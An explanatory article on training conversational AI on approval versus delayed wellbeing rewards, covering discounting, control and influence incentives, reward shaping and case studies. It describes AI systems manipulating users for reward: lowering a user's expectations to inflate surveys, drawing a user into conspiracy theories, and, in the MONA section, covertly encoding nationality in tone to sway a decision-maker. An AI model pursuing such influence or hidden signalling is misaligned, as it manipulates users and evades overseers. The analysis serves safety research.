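# Training conversational AI on wellbeing measured months later, compared with short-sighted (myopic) training

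## Rewarding the next reply and rewarding the months that follow

Companies that build conversational AI train their systems partly on reactions people give within seconds or minutes. A rater prefers one answer to another, or a user presses a thumbs-up, and training makes similar answers more likely. People talk to chatbots about their marriages, careers and low moods, and some researchers have proposed training on how users are doing weeks or months after the conversations. That proposal conflicts with an older idea in AI safety, which is to keep training short-sighted, or myopic, so that a system isn't rewarded for its long-term effects on a person.

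A user might talk to a chatbot every Sunday evening for half a year about a job that makes her unhappy, with about twenty replies in each conversation. When she presses thumbs-up under one of them, the developer learns that she liked that reply just after reading it. This signal is tied to a specific reply and is very easy to collect, but it doesn't show whether she resigned the next morning or whether resigning was wise.

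At week 26, the developer can ask her how satisfied she is with her life and whether she regrets what she decided. Her answers come much closer to measuring what she wanted from the conversations. But the developer has only one set of answers for 26 conversations and about 520 replies, and can't tell from them which replies helped. Her answers may also reflect other changes in her life, such as a new manager or a new relationship. They depend, too, on her habits and standards of judgement, which the conversations may have changed.

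The thumbs-up is an example of per-turn approval, a rating or preference that someone gives to a single response, or at the end of one conversation, before anyone knows its consequences. If the developer uses the survey for training, it becomes a delayed wellbeing reward, which scores conversations by how the user is doing weeks or months later.

### Policies, episodes and discounting

In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions, receives a number called a reward, and becomes more likely to repeat the actions that led to higher rewards. The policy is the rule it uses to pick an action in a given situation. For a chatbot, the policy is the language model, which assigns a probability to every possible reply given the conversation so far. An episode is the stretch of interaction over which training adds up rewards. It can be as short as one reply or, in principle, as long as half a year.

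The discount factor, written γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much a later reward counts. Each step of delay multiplies the reward by γ once more, so an action receives credit for

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where r₀ is the reward that follows at once and the other terms come one, two and three steps later. Suppose a step is a week. A reward 26 weeks away then carries the weight γ²⁶. With γ at 0.9 it keeps about 6% of its value, and with γ at 0.99 about 77%. With γ at 0 it keeps nothing, and only r₀ is left. The optimization horizon is the number of later steps that count in this way, and training with a horizon of one step is myopic optimization.

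The effect of a discount factor depends on the length of a step. If each reply is a step, the week-26 survey comes 520 steps after the first conversation, and a discount factor of 0.99 leaves it with about half a percent of its weight. Where the episode ends matters just as much. If a developer treats each Sunday's conversation as a complete episode, the survey is excluded even with a discount factor of 1.

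The usual way of training on approval is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Raters compare candidate responses to the same prompt, and the developer fits a second model, the reward model, to their choices. The reward model gives each response a score r, typically such that

P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

The chatbot then generates new replies, the reward model scores them, and training shifts the chatbot towards higher scores, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. The reward model's input is the conversation up to and including the reply, so what happens afterwards can influence this training only through a rater's guess about it. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe these single-session labels as cheap to collect and easy to optimize, which largely explains their popularity. Some developers instead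 ask raters to judge a whole conversation. This gives raters more to judge, but they still do so before the user has acted on anything.

### Three meanings of "short-sighted"

"Myopic" can describe a training rule, the person who judges the replies, or the finished model. One of these can be myopic when the others are not, and failing to distinguish them causes a good deal of confusion.

When "myopic" describes a training rule, it refers to how far ahead the rule optimizes. A developer who reinforces each reply only by that reply's own score is optimizing myopically, whatever the score measures.

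Even when training has a horizon of one step, the evaluator may look far ahead. A clinician comparing two replies can choose the more upsetting one because she expects it to help the user months later. Later effects then influence training through her forecast, and some safety researchers favour this arrangement for that reason. Training can also have a long horizon while the ratings are short-sighted. For example, a developer could add up thumbs-ups over six months at a weekly discount factor of 0.99. Each rating would be a judgement of the moment, but the policy would earn reward for making the user more inclined to press thumbs-up over time.

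A model has myopic cognition if it does not itself pursue later consequences. Myopic optimization does not guarantee myopic cognition. Language models learn first from text written by people who plan, and if planning happens to produce replies that raters like, training on single replies will strengthen the planning too. A long training horizon does not guarantee that a model will pursue later consequences, either. A policy trained over months might acquire only a useful habit, such as asking about sleep, without representing why the habit helps. Developers choose the training horizon, but someone has to study the model to find out whether its cognition is myopic.

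Anderson and colleagues suggest a method that doesn't fit neatly into these distinctions. They would train value models to predict from the opening part of a conversation how it will eventually turn out, and use the predictions to supply reward along the way. If a developer fitted such a predictor to week-26 surveys and reinforced each reply only by its predicted survey score, the discount factor would be zero. But the reply with the highest reward would be the one that most raises the expected survey score at week 26, given how the later conversations usually go. Training with a long horizon would have selected roughly the same reply. To judge how short-sighted the training is, one therefore has to know what data the reward was fitted to, as well as the discount factor.

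### What developers train on now

Published systems already use a range of delays, mostly shorter ones to train a model and longer ones to test it.

Emoji reactions are a quick form of feedback. Users of Meta's assistant can press and hold a reply to leave a heart, and they do so for about 0.1% of messages. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict these hearts and combined it with rewards for helpfulness and safety. In a live test, hearts rose by 28% under the heavier of two weightings for the heart reward. The replies also became bubblier, and with too much weight on hearts, the model began producing repetitive farewells that sent the user love.

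Han and colleagues picked the heart reaction as a stand-in for retention, meaning whether users come back. They warn that very long-term signals such as retention can be much harder to model. Users whose share of hearts on the first day was ten percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of being active between days 8 and 14. This is a correlation among users, with some controls for first-day activity. People who are inclined to stay may also be inclined to leave hearts, in which case training for hearts might not make anyone more likely to stay.

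An earlier case comes from Chai, an app for talking to fictional friends, mentors and characters. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) labelled each reply by what the user did next. In the simplest version, a reply counted as engaging if the user answered it; other labels used star ratings or requests for a different reply. A reward model learned to predict the label. At each turn, the app generated several candidate replies, four in one set of tests, and showed the user the highest-scoring one. This method left the chatbot's own weights unchanged. With a language model that is very small by present standards, mean conversation length rose by up to 70% and retention by more than 30%.

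Chai measured retention on the thirtieth day in groups of at least 10,000 new users. It used this measure to evaluate models rather than to train them because, as Irvine and colleagues explain, a developer must run the same chatbot for the same people for thirty days to get a result. Chai tested retention only on systems that had already beaten the previous best on conversation length, a short-term measure.

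That filter may not be harmless, because long conversations may not reliably lead to long-term use of a product. *Learning from a Generative AI Predecessor* (2024) reports that, among users of Zo, an earlier Microsoft chatbot, those with the longest sessions went on to have fewer sessions than average, and those with the most sessions had shorter ones. This is a correlation from one retired chatbot. Still, even developers who care only about engagement have to decide over what period they want it.

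Meta's more recent work on companion-style characters for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger shows the split between training and testing especially clearly. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes fifteen successive versions of a model, eight of which were released to the public between July 2024 and April 2025. Training took a conversation up to some point and optimized only the next reply. The main reward came from paid annotators' preferences. Models of user behaviour, including one that predicted whether the user would continue within ten minutes, helped select training examples.

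Each public release then went through a seven-day randomized comparison with the version before it. Engagement breadth measured how regularly users showed up during the week, and engagement depth measured how much those who showed up used the product. Seven of the eight releases improved on the baseline. The largest gains were 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth, from different versions. The other release had overfitted to judgements of single replies, and a week was long enough to reveal it. On prompts from real users, the reward model scored its replies above the old ones 70.7% of the time, well above the usual range, but depth fell by 2.9% and breadth barely changed.

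The seven-day results never entered the reward for any reply, but they did influence what Meta kept. Nie and colleagues report, for example, that they switched to a different reinforcement learning algorithm because it produced better engagement in these tests. In a process like this, the horizon is one reply within a training run and a week in the developers' choices between runs, so whether the process is myopic depends on which of the two is meant.

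All of these signals record what users do or what annotators like. Recommender systems, which choose the next video or article for a user, have also put people's considered opinions into the reward. In *Reward Shaping for User Satisfaction* (2025), Christakopoulou, Xu and colleagues used surveys that asked people to rate items they had already consumed. Since surveys cover only a tiny fraction of what people consume, a second network estimated the missing answers, and the recommending policy's reward drew on those estimates. They tested the method in live experiments on a large commercial platform. It is the closest working method to a wellbeing reward, but the survey questions are about an item rather than the person's life. Most of the reward also consists of predicted answers, so a policy can learn to raise the predictions without satisfying users. With a survey at week 26, answers would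 be even sparser.

Among the makers of general-purpose assistants, OpenAI has made the clearest public statement of intent. It published *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) after withdrawing an update that had made the model too agreeable. The company wrote that it had changed how it uses feedback and was working on better ways to measure whether ChatGPT is useful to people in the long run, beyond whether they like an answer at the time. It did not say that long-term usefulness had become a training reward. OpenAI added that it tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that the product is useful. Return visits are weak evidence of that, since a person who has come to depend on a chatbot returns too. More recently, Digital Trends' *ChatGPT's yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* reports OpenAI's figures from extended simulated conversations about self-harm,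 in which newer models followed its safety policies in roughly 99% of responses, against 86% for an earlier model. These figures measure the quality of replies, and tests with simulated users can't show how people fare months later.

The most likely place to find training on later wellbeing is a product built for mental health, and Ash, a chatbot from the start-up Slingshot AI, comes close. *Mental Health Generative AI is Safe, Promotes Social Health, and Reduces Depression* (Hull, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) followed 305 adults with at least moderate depression or anxiety, who filled in questionnaires every two weeks for six weeks and again at week 10. By week 10, scores on a standard depression scale had fallen by 0.93 standard deviations. The study had no comparison group, and people who sign up while feeling bad tend to feel better ten weeks later anyway, so it can't show how much of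 the improvement was due to Ash. The researchers used the questionnaires to evaluate Ash, and the paper's account of training mentions therapy transcripts and clinicians' annotations but no reward computed from the later scores.

The company's publicity is vaguer. Slingshot AI's *Slingshot Launches Ash, the First AI Designed for Therapy* mentions reinforcement learning from "both immediate and longer-term signals" without naming them. Nebius, which supplied the computing power, gives a fuller list in a promotional page, *Training Ash, Slingshot AI’s foundation LLM for psychology*. The most heavily weighted part of the reward is a model trained on thousands of comparisons by clinical experts. The other parts are users' ratings, their returns to the app, cues in their language, and scores from another language model. The experts' comparisons are meant to favour long-term clinical outcomes,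 but they reflect what the experts expect to happen, and the list includes no later wellbeing survey.

As of October 2026, no developer appears to have publicly reported training a conversational system on its users' wellbeing measured months later. Companies disclose little about the rewards they use in training, so some may have done this without reporting it.

| System | Source of the reward | Slowest measure on record | Use of that measure |
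|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's assistant (Han and colleagues) | Predicted hearts, helpfulness, safety | Activity on days 8–14 | Choosing the signal |
| Chai (Irvine and colleagues) | User's next action or star rating | Return on day 30 | Evaluation |
| Meta's characters (Nie and colleagues) | Mainly annotators' preferences | Engagement over 7 days | Comparing versions |
| Recommender (Christakopoulou and colleagues) | Surveyed and estimated satisfaction | Survey about a consumed item | Training reward |
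| Ash (Hull and colleagues; Nebius) | Clinicians' comparisons, user signals, model judge | Depression and anxiety at week 10 | Evaluation |

Proposals to close the gap are recent. In *Long-term Measurements*, Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) criticize existing reinforcement learning for language models because it is based only on immediate preferences. They want developers to track changes such as the loss of cognitive skills across many sessions, and to turn the measurements into rewards or constraints for training. Anderson and colleagues ask providers to offer at least one opt-in mode aimed at long-term wellbeing, while continuing to use ordinary approval for tasks like coding and summarization. Their example is a user who keeps asking for reassurance about someone's ambiguous romantic signals. "They're probably just busy" is a fine answer once, but repeating it for weeks can delay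 an honest look at the situation, and training on ratings of single replies does not penalize that.

The most expensive remedy Anderson and colleagues propose is to compare whole trajectories, preferring those that end in less regret or greater clarity. To measure these outcomes, they suggest opt-in follow-ups days or weeks after the conversations. Developers would first use the results for evaluation, and would train only on measures that had proved valid.

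## How a delayed wellbeing reward makes influence on the user part of the objective

If a developer trains on the week-26 survey, the woman who spends her Sunday evenings talking about her job gives a rating half a year later, and training makes the replies that tend to precede high ratings more likely. A chatbot that only talks can change her beliefs about the job, her mood on Monday morning, her expectations of work and her decisions about it, but it can't replace her manager or raise her salary. The things it can change are all part of her user state, which covers her beliefs, preferences, habits, moods and standards of judgement. A change in her user state may lead her to resign or ask for a transfer, which changes the life she rates at week 26.

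The chatbot can earn the reward only by changing something in the user's life, and it can do that only by changing her, so every effect of a reply on the survey passes through her. The designers of a wellbeing reward therefore intend the chatbot to influence its users. This differs from the usual worry about recommender systems manipulating their users, in which people think of influence as a shortcut the designers didn't want.

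### Control incentives

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, worked out how to read such incentives off a drawing. A causal influence diagram is a set of nodes joined by arrows, with no loops. One node stands for the system's decision, which may be a single reply or the choice of a whole policy. Another stands for utility, the quantity that training maximizes. The remaining nodes stand for facts about the world, and an arrow between two of them means that one directly affects the other. For the Sunday conversations, the main path is

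reply → user state → actions → life at week 26 → survey answer → reward

A further arrow runs directly from the user state to the survey answer, because she judges her life by her own standards.

An instrumental control incentive on a variable X exists when changing X is a means by which the decision can affect utility. The definition rests on a thought experiment. Start from a best policy and leave everything as that policy would have it, except X, which takes the value it would have had under some other decision d. Then let the changed X have its effect on utility. There is a control incentive on X if, for every best policy,

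E[U with X as it would be under d | what the system observes] ≠ E[U | what the system observes]

where U is total utility and E denotes an expected value. Everitt and colleagues proved that a diagram admits such an incentive exactly when a path of arrows leads from the decision through X to utility. "Admits" means that at least one way of filling in the probabilities and rewards produces the incentive. The user state lies on such a path, and so do her actions and her life.

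The paper's example is a system that recommends posts and earns reward for clicks. A post can get a click because it suits the user, or it can change the user's opinions so that later clicks are more likely. The incentive to change opinions goes away if the system is instead rewarded for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original preferences. The system still has a reason to recommend suitable posts, because they raise predicted clicks even if the user's opinions stay the same. The same fix would leave the wellbeing chatbot with nothing to learn, because a reward that ignored every change in the user would score all replies alike.

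The diagram can't rank incentives by strength, so it can't show whether training would favour helping her write a job application or lowering her hopes. It also describes the best policies for an objective, but a trained model may fall well short of those or reach them without representing her state.

The user is still part of the diagram when training rewards per-turn approval, because a flattering reply lifts her mood and her mood raises the rating. But if training optimizes only that rating, the path ends when she gives it. If reassurance every Sunday slowly makes her more passive, her passivity doesn't increase the chatbot's reward, so it is a side effect and doesn't count as a control incentive.

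*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) uses a broader definition of influence, which can include changes to the user that are not a means to reward. Under this definition, an objective has an influence incentive if every best policy makes the user develop differently from how she would have if the system had done nothing. Approval training can therefore create an influence incentive without a control incentive on her later state. Training on the survey normally creates both, because a chatbot could not raise her answer if it left her exactly as she would have been anyway.

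### A better life or a lower standard

A user's answer at week 26 depends on her life at that point and on the standard she uses to judge it. A chatbot can raise the answer by changing either one.

Carroll and colleagues illustrate the second possibility with Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later request for junk food. The assistant's training rewards her future satisfaction. Soothing her worries about her health raises that satisfaction more than continually encouraging her to eat better, so the best policy under this reward is to soothe her and go along with the junk food. Alice ends up truly satisfied, so checking whether her survey answers are honest would not reveal a problem. But when she made her original request, she might have been horrified by this outcome.

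In their model, a person's cognitive state, which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions, changes alongside the outside world and determines how she evaluates what happens. This raises the question of which state to use for the evaluation. A week-26 survey on whether she regrets her decisions comes close to an objective they call final reward, which evaluates the whole history using her last cognitive state. They describe it as a carte blanche for influence, because objections she held at the start don't count once she has dropped them. Another of their characters, Bob, would rate being shown conspiracy theories at −100 beforehand and at +100 once he believes them, and final reward would count only the +100.

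Changing the standard by which a user judges her life can help her more than improving the life. Someone who counts every ordinary working day as a failure may need a gentler standard more than a new job, and helping her adopt one is a normal aim of therapy. Carroll and colleagues likewise note that the influence in their examples can look welcome if the story changes and the mathematics stays the same. They add that beneficial influence may be the main reason to use therapy chatbots and educational assistants. Standards also change without a chatbot. Anderson and colleagues cite psychological research showing that people habituate, so short-term gains in how they feel may not last. Deciding whose judgement should count requires a rule that the survey doesn't provide.

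Some outcome measures are more sensitive than others to a shift in the user's standards. Anderson and colleagues list reduced regret, progress toward goals, better self-regulation, better relationships and more accurate beliefs among the outcomes they care about. Regret is entirely a judgement, and progress toward a goal can come from making the goal easier to reach. Accuracy of belief is the easiest to check independently, at least for beliefs about facts. For studies, they recommend established questionnaires such as the Satisfaction with Life Scale, which ask people to rate their own lives, so scores can still rise because people's standards have changed.

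Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, offer a way to separate a reply's effect on the user's life from its effect on the standard she judges her life by. They call part of the world delicate if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to manipulate, and they would count only the effects of an action that don't pass through the delicate part. If a developer treats the user's standard as delicate, the reward becomes the answer she would give about her changed life by the standard she would have kept under some default reply. No one observes that answer, and Farquhar, Carey and Everitt point out that experiments can't identify such effects beyond a single time step, so the developer would have to rely on a model of how standards change. A policy with no incentive to shift her standard could also still shift it as a side effect.

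### Reassuring, challenging or lowering expectations

An invented example shows how much the choice between the two paths can matter. Suppose the chatbot can handle the Sunday conversations in three ways. It can reassure the woman that things will settle down. It can challenge her by asking each week why she still hasn't spoken to her manager. Or it can lower her expectations by telling her that work is rarely fulfilling and that most people feel the same way.

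| Approach | Weekly mean approval (0 to 1) | Reported wellbeing, week 26 | Actual functioning, week 26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reassure | 0.9 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Challenge | 0.6 | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| Lower expectations | 0.7 | 7.0 | 5.0 |

Lowered expectations leave her functioning exactly as well as reassurance does, but she reports two points more because she asks less of her life. The developer scores each approach by

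score = approval + L × (wellbeing / 10)

where L is the weight on the late outcome. The result depends on L and on which wellbeing column the developer uses.

| L | Reports: reassure | Reports: challenge | Reports: lower | Functioning: reassure | Functioning: challenge | Functioning: lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| 1 | 1.40 | 1.25 | 1.40 | 1.40 | 1.25 | 1.20 |
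| 2 | 1.90 | 1.90 | 2.10 | 1.90 | 1.90 | 1.70 |
| 3 | 2.40 | 2.55 | 2.80 | 2.40 | 2.55 | 2.20 |

When the delayed reward measures reports, lowering expectations scores higher than reassurance once L exceeds 1. Challenging never scores highest, because lowering expectations gets both higher approval and higher reports than challenging does. When the delayed reward measures actual functioning, reassurance scores highest until L reaches 2, after which challenging does. A developer who trains on reports and finds the chatbot still too soothing might raise L further, which would widen the lead of lowering expectations over both alternatives.

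These weights are larger than they look. If the developer adds up 26 weekly approval scores and one survey score with weight w, then L is w/26. A survey that counts as much as one week's approval gives an L of about 0.04, and the chatbot keeps reassuring the user. Its behaviour changes only if a perfect survey score counts for more than 26 weeks of perfect approval, or about 145 weeks with a weekly discount factor of 0.9.

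The ranking also depends on the invented two-point shift. If lowering her expectations had added only one point to her reports, that approach would never have ranked first, and challenging her would have ranked first above L = 2 even with reports. In general, when L is large, the ranking depends on whether a chatbot can more easily shift a person's standard by some amount or improve her life by the same amount. That is an empirical question, and the answer probably differs between a user who wants to sleep better and one who wonders whether her career was worth it.

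Both control incentives appear in this example. At L = 3 with reports, lowering expectations scores highest, at 2.80. If her standard were restored to what reassurance would have left, her report would fall to 5.0 and the score to 2.20, so there is an incentive to control her standard. Suppose instead that she kept the lowered standard but had the functioning that challenging would have produced. If the two effects add up, she would report 8.5 and the score would rise to 3.25, so there is also an incentive to control her functioning. A chatbot that did both would score higher than any of the three approaches alone. Its user would be better off and easier to please, and the survey couldn't show how much of the gain came from each change.

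If the developer measures functioning, the chatbot can't earn reward by changing her standard, but it can still earn reward by influencing her in other ways. Challenging her scores best in the right-hand columns because it changes what she believes and does. If functioning were measured by days at work and hours of sleep, a chatbot could earn reward by talking her into staying in a job she had good reason to leave.

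### Crediting the whole half-year

The example compares whole half-years, but training adjusts the probabilities of individual replies, so the developer needs some way to carry the survey back to them. The most direct is to credit every reply with the return of the entire trajectory. Standard policy-gradient methods change the model's parameters in proportion to

Σ Gₜ ∇ log π(replyₜ | conversation so far)

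where Gₜ is the reward that follows reply t and the gradient ∇ points in the direction that makes that reply more likely. If the survey is the only reward and the discount factor is 1, Gₜ is the same number for all 520 replies. Training strengthens the wise remark in week 3 and the clumsy one in week 9 equally, and only averaging over many users can separate them.

That takes a great many users. Suppose survey scores vary between people with a standard deviation of 2 points, and the 1.5-point benefit of challenging is spread evenly over the 520 replies. By a common rule of thumb for two-group experiments, detecting the benefit of the whole approach takes about 30 users per group, while detecting the benefit of a single reply takes about 7.7 million. This method therefore detects the effects of consistent habits far more readily than those of single well-judged replies. Such habits include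 steadily asking hard questions and steadily lowering someone's expectations.

Anderson and colleagues propose comparing whole trajectories, which also avoids having to decide which reply to credit. This creates the same incentive to influence the user as a numerical return does, because a trajectory can win the comparison if the user's life improves or if the user comes to judge it by a lower standard.

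### Predictions along the way

A developer who finds one survey per half-year too sparse can use a value model and give reward whenever the predicted answer improves. The safest known way of doing this is potential-based shaping. Let Φ(s), the potential, be the prediction in situation s. Moving from s to the next situation s′ then earns an extra reward of

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

on top of the ordinary one. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that this addition leaves the best policies unchanged, whatever function serves as the potential.

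The proof is a matter of cancellation, which *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) sets out briefly. Add up the discounted extra rewards over T steps, and each intermediate potential appears once with a plus and once with a minus. Only the two ends survive:

G′ = G + γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

Here G is the original return and G′ is the shaped one. The starting situation s₀ doesn't depend on the policy. In an endless interaction, the term γᵀΦ(s_T) goes to zero if γ is below 1 and the potential is bounded. In an episode that ends, such as a half-year that closes with a survey, the developer has to set the final potential to zero, as *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) notes. Either way, every policy's return shifts by the same amount, so their ranking doesn't change.

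This version of the invented example counts only survey points, with a discount factor of 1 and a single prediction at week 13. The prediction starts at 5.0 and by week 13 has risen to 5.5 if the assistant challenges the user, or 6.5 if it lowers the user's expectations. Challenging earns 0.5 in the first half and 6.5 − 5.5 = 1.0 in the second, for a total of 1.5. Lowering expectations earns 1.5 and then 0.5, for a total of 2.0, so it is still half a point ahead. Each total equals the survey score minus the starting 5.0.

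Suppose the developer distrusts that approach and sets its week-13 potential to 3.0 by hand. The approach now loses 2.0 in the first half and gains 4.0 in the second, for a total of 2.0 again. A potential can't serve as a penalty for manipulation, because the learner later regains whatever reward it loses. Anderson and colleagues say that shaping helps assign credit but doesn't help specify the goal, and they value it because it introduces no new optimum. For the same reason, it can't remove a bad optimum, so if lowering expectations was the best policy for the survey before shaping, it remains the best afterward.

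Shaping changes the course of learning. Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, showed that for several learning algorithms, a learner with shaping rewards makes the same updates as a learner without them whose initial value estimates are based on the potential. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cautions against extending this equivalence to arbitrary learning rules or to nonlinear function approximation, which includes neural networks. A language model might therefore end up with a different policy after shaping. But shaping is meant to make the late reward easier to learn from, so it seems more likely to bring out the incentive sooner than to weaken it.

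The guarantee no longer holds if the developer adds each week's prediction to the reward without subtracting the previous one. Ng and colleagues also proved that, without further assumptions about the environment, adding any reward to transitions that doesn't follow the original formula may change which policy is best. If lowering the user's expectations raises the prediction in week 3 and challenging the user raises it only in week 20, the higher prediction is added to the reward seventeen more times for lowering expectations. Training would then favour quick improvement over lasting improvement, even with an accurate value model.

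The cancellation also fails if training ignores later steps. Suppose the developer computes F with a γ of 0.99 but reinforces each reply only by its own immediate reward. The term −Φ(s) is the same for every reply to a given conversation, and no later step cancels γΦ(s′). Myopic optimization therefore turns the potential from a training aid into the objective. Apart from any ordinary reward, the best reply is the one that most raises the predicted survey answer.

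### Labelling each reply with the later outcome

A developer can get the same result without shaping. After week 26, the developer attaches the survey score to every reply the woman received, does the same for thousands of other users, fits a reward model to these labels, and trains the chatbot on single replies. Like rewarding each reply by its predicted survey score, this is myopic in steps but not in time. Each reply still affects the reward through the user's state over the following months, just as it does when training credits the whole half-year.

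One round of labelling restricts what the chatbot can learn, because the labels reflect how an earlier version went on to behave. A reply that sets up a later one gets credit for doing so only if the earlier chatbot tended to give that later reply. Suppose that telling the woman most people dislike their jobs raises her answer only when the chatbot repeats the message for months. If the earlier chatbot rarely repeated it, the labels will show little benefit. But when developers retrain the chatbot, the new version says it slightly more often, the next set of labels reflects that, and the estimated benefit grows. Reinforcement learning textbooks call this loop policy iteration. In small problems with exact estimates, it ends at the policy that is best over the full horizon, although each round optimizes only one step.

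There is experimental evidence that training with a one-step horizon can fail when the reward is based on outcomes. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite synthetic loan applications without the applicant's nationality, and a decision-maker then accepted or rejected them based on the rewritten text. By design, nationality always predicted the correct decision, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. In one version, they trained the rewriting step on its own immediate reward, computed by having a frozen model make the decision and checking whether it was right. The rewriting model learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summaries, and the frozen model's decisions came to depend on it.

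The frozen model plays the same role as the user in the Sunday conversations. The rewriting model earned its reward by influencing whoever acted next, and the one-step horizon didn't prevent this because the score already included the consequences. The experiment had only two steps, and its hidden cue was perfectly reliable. A survey answer half a year later is a much noisier signal, so a chatbot would need far more data to learn anything comparable. Farquhar and colleagues' own method excludes scores that depend on observed outcomes and uses an overseer's forecast instead.

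## How the length of the horizon changes which kinds of influence pay

Researchers have given conflicting advice about how long the horizon should be. Some recommend keeping systems myopic so that they gain nothing from changing their users. Others have described systems that gain from influencing users even with a one-step horizon, and YouTube has explored longer horizons partly to remove a harmful kind of influence. Carroll and colleagues reconcile these views by pointing to three effects of a longer horizon. It gives a system time for kinds of influence that a short horizon rules out. It also gives slow influence that reduces reward at first time to make up the loss. Finally, it makes long-term damage count against the influence that caused it, if that damage lowers later ratings. Whether a longer horizon protects users therefore depends on the kind of influence.

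### A model in which the rater changes

Reinforcement learning researchers usually describe a problem as a Markov decision process. It has a set of situations S, a set of actions A, a rule T that gives the probability of each next situation, and a single reward function R. Carroll and colleagues add a set Θ of cognitive states and give each cognitive state θ its own reward function, R_θ. The rule for what happens next becomes

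T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

which is the probability that action a, taken in situation s with a person in state θ, leads to situation s′ and state θ′. They call this a dynamic-reward Markov decision process. In the Sunday conversations, s would cover the woman's job, her manager and her savings. Her mood, her beliefs about work and the standards she judges it by would belong to θ, and a would be the chatbot's next reply.

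A reward function in this model isn't a person's deepest wish. It is whatever the best available method of learning rewards would infer from her in her present state, so a bad mood or a false belief can change it. Most of the paper's results about horizons use real-time reward, one of eight objectives it compares. Under real-time reward, the person rates each step as she is at that step, and the system maximizes

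U = R_θ₀(s₀, a₀, s₁) + R_θ₁(s₁, a₁, s₂) + … over H steps

where H is the horizon. A developer who adds up clicks or thumbs-ups over many steps is roughly maximizing this sum.

Carroll and colleagues measure influence against an inactive system, which does nothing at every step. With that system in place, the person's states follow some probability distribution over the sequence θ₀, θ₁, θ₂ and so on, and this is her natural evolution. A policy π influences her if

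P(θ₀, θ₁, … | π) ≠ P(θ₀, θ₁, … | inactive system)

and an objective creates an influence incentive if this inequality holds for every policy that is optimal under it.

Carroll and colleagues admit that inaction is hard to define in practice. An inactive chatbot might be one that declines every request, or one that the woman never installed. In the second case, she might have spent her Sunday evenings talking to her sister. The same policy could therefore count as more or less influential depending on which comparison the developer chose.

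### Influence that takes time to pay

Some kinds of influence take many steps, such as teaching someone a complex concept. If one needs at least N steps, a system trained on shorter episodes can't complete it within an episode, so training can't reinforce the whole of it. Suppose it takes ten weekly conversations to lower a user's expectations of work. If each conversation is its own episode, no episode contains the whole change, but a half-year episode can. Training on single conversations could still lower the user's expectations as a side effect, if the rewards happened to favour small pushes in that direction. Lengthening the horizon can add slower kinds of influence, and it doesn't rule out any of the quicker ones.

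Even when a system can influence a user, doing so may reduce its total reward. Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with the example of Bob, who rates conspiracy theories at −100 before he believes them and +100 afterward. He rates being left alone at +10 before he believes them and −100 afterward. Showing him conspiracy theories once makes him a believer at the next step, and leaving him alone for one step restores his old views. A system that shows him conspiracy theories at every step therefore gets −100 at first and +100 at each later step.

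| Horizon | Always leave Bob alone | Always show conspiracies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 |
| 4 | 40 | 200 |
| 10 | 100 | 800 |

With a horizon of one or two steps, the best policy leaves Bob alone. With a horizon of three steps, influencing him scores higher than leaving him alone, and the difference grows by 90 points with each additional step.

Only severe discounting would protect him. In an endless interaction with discount factor γ, showing conspiracies is worth −100 + 100γ/(1 − γ) and leaving him alone is worth 10/(1 − γ), so showing conspiracies is worth more whenever γ exceeds 0.55. If a developer treated each week as a step, a discount factor of 0.9 may sound like fairly heavy discounting, but it would be far above that threshold.

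A short horizon would also block influence that many people would welcome. In the paper's second example, which has exactly the same numbers, Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone when an AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out. She rates the nudge at −100 while she is tired and at +100 once exercise has given her energy. Because the numbers are the same, a horizon of two steps prevents both this nudge and the influence that would draw Bob into conspiracy theories.

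One objection to the example's arithmetic is that if Bob dreads becoming a conspiracy theorist, perhaps his first rating should be much worse than −100, and should get worse as the horizon lengthens. Carroll and colleagues reply that this would amount to strategic voting by the early Bob against the later one. The later Bob could exaggerate too, and the two would keep raising their numbers forever. A deeper difficulty is that adding the ratings assumes a point from one Bob is worth the same as a point from the other.

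Another example shows what can go wrong with that assumption. A person rates inaction at 5 and influence at 0. After being influenced, she rates everything 20 points higher, so inaction gets 25 and influence gets 20. In both states, she prefers inaction by five points. With a horizon of one step, the system does nothing. With any longer horizon, influencing her lowers her current rating by five points but raises her next one by twenty, so the best policy influences her at every step except the last. A chatbot could similarly raise its ratings by making a strict rater more generous, even if she never came to prefer how it treated her.

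### Theorem 1

Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for a restricted class of cases. The person has two cognitive states, θ₀ before influence and θ₁ after it. The numbers of situations and actions are finite, and chance plays no part. She changes only if the system takes a particular influencing action in a situation it is able to reach, and she can never change back. For any policy π, let

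r̄(π, s, θ) = lim (1/h) × (real-time reward over the first h steps), as h → ∞

be its average reward per step in an endless run that starts in situation s with the person in state θ. Theorem 1 concerns cases in which some policy π satisfies

r̄(π, s₁, θ₁) − max r̄(π₀, s₀, θ₀) > ε

for a positive number ε. Here s₀ is the starting situation, s₁ is the situation just after the influencing action, and the maximum covers every policy π₀ that never influences her. In such cases real-time reward creates an influence incentive once the horizon is long enough.

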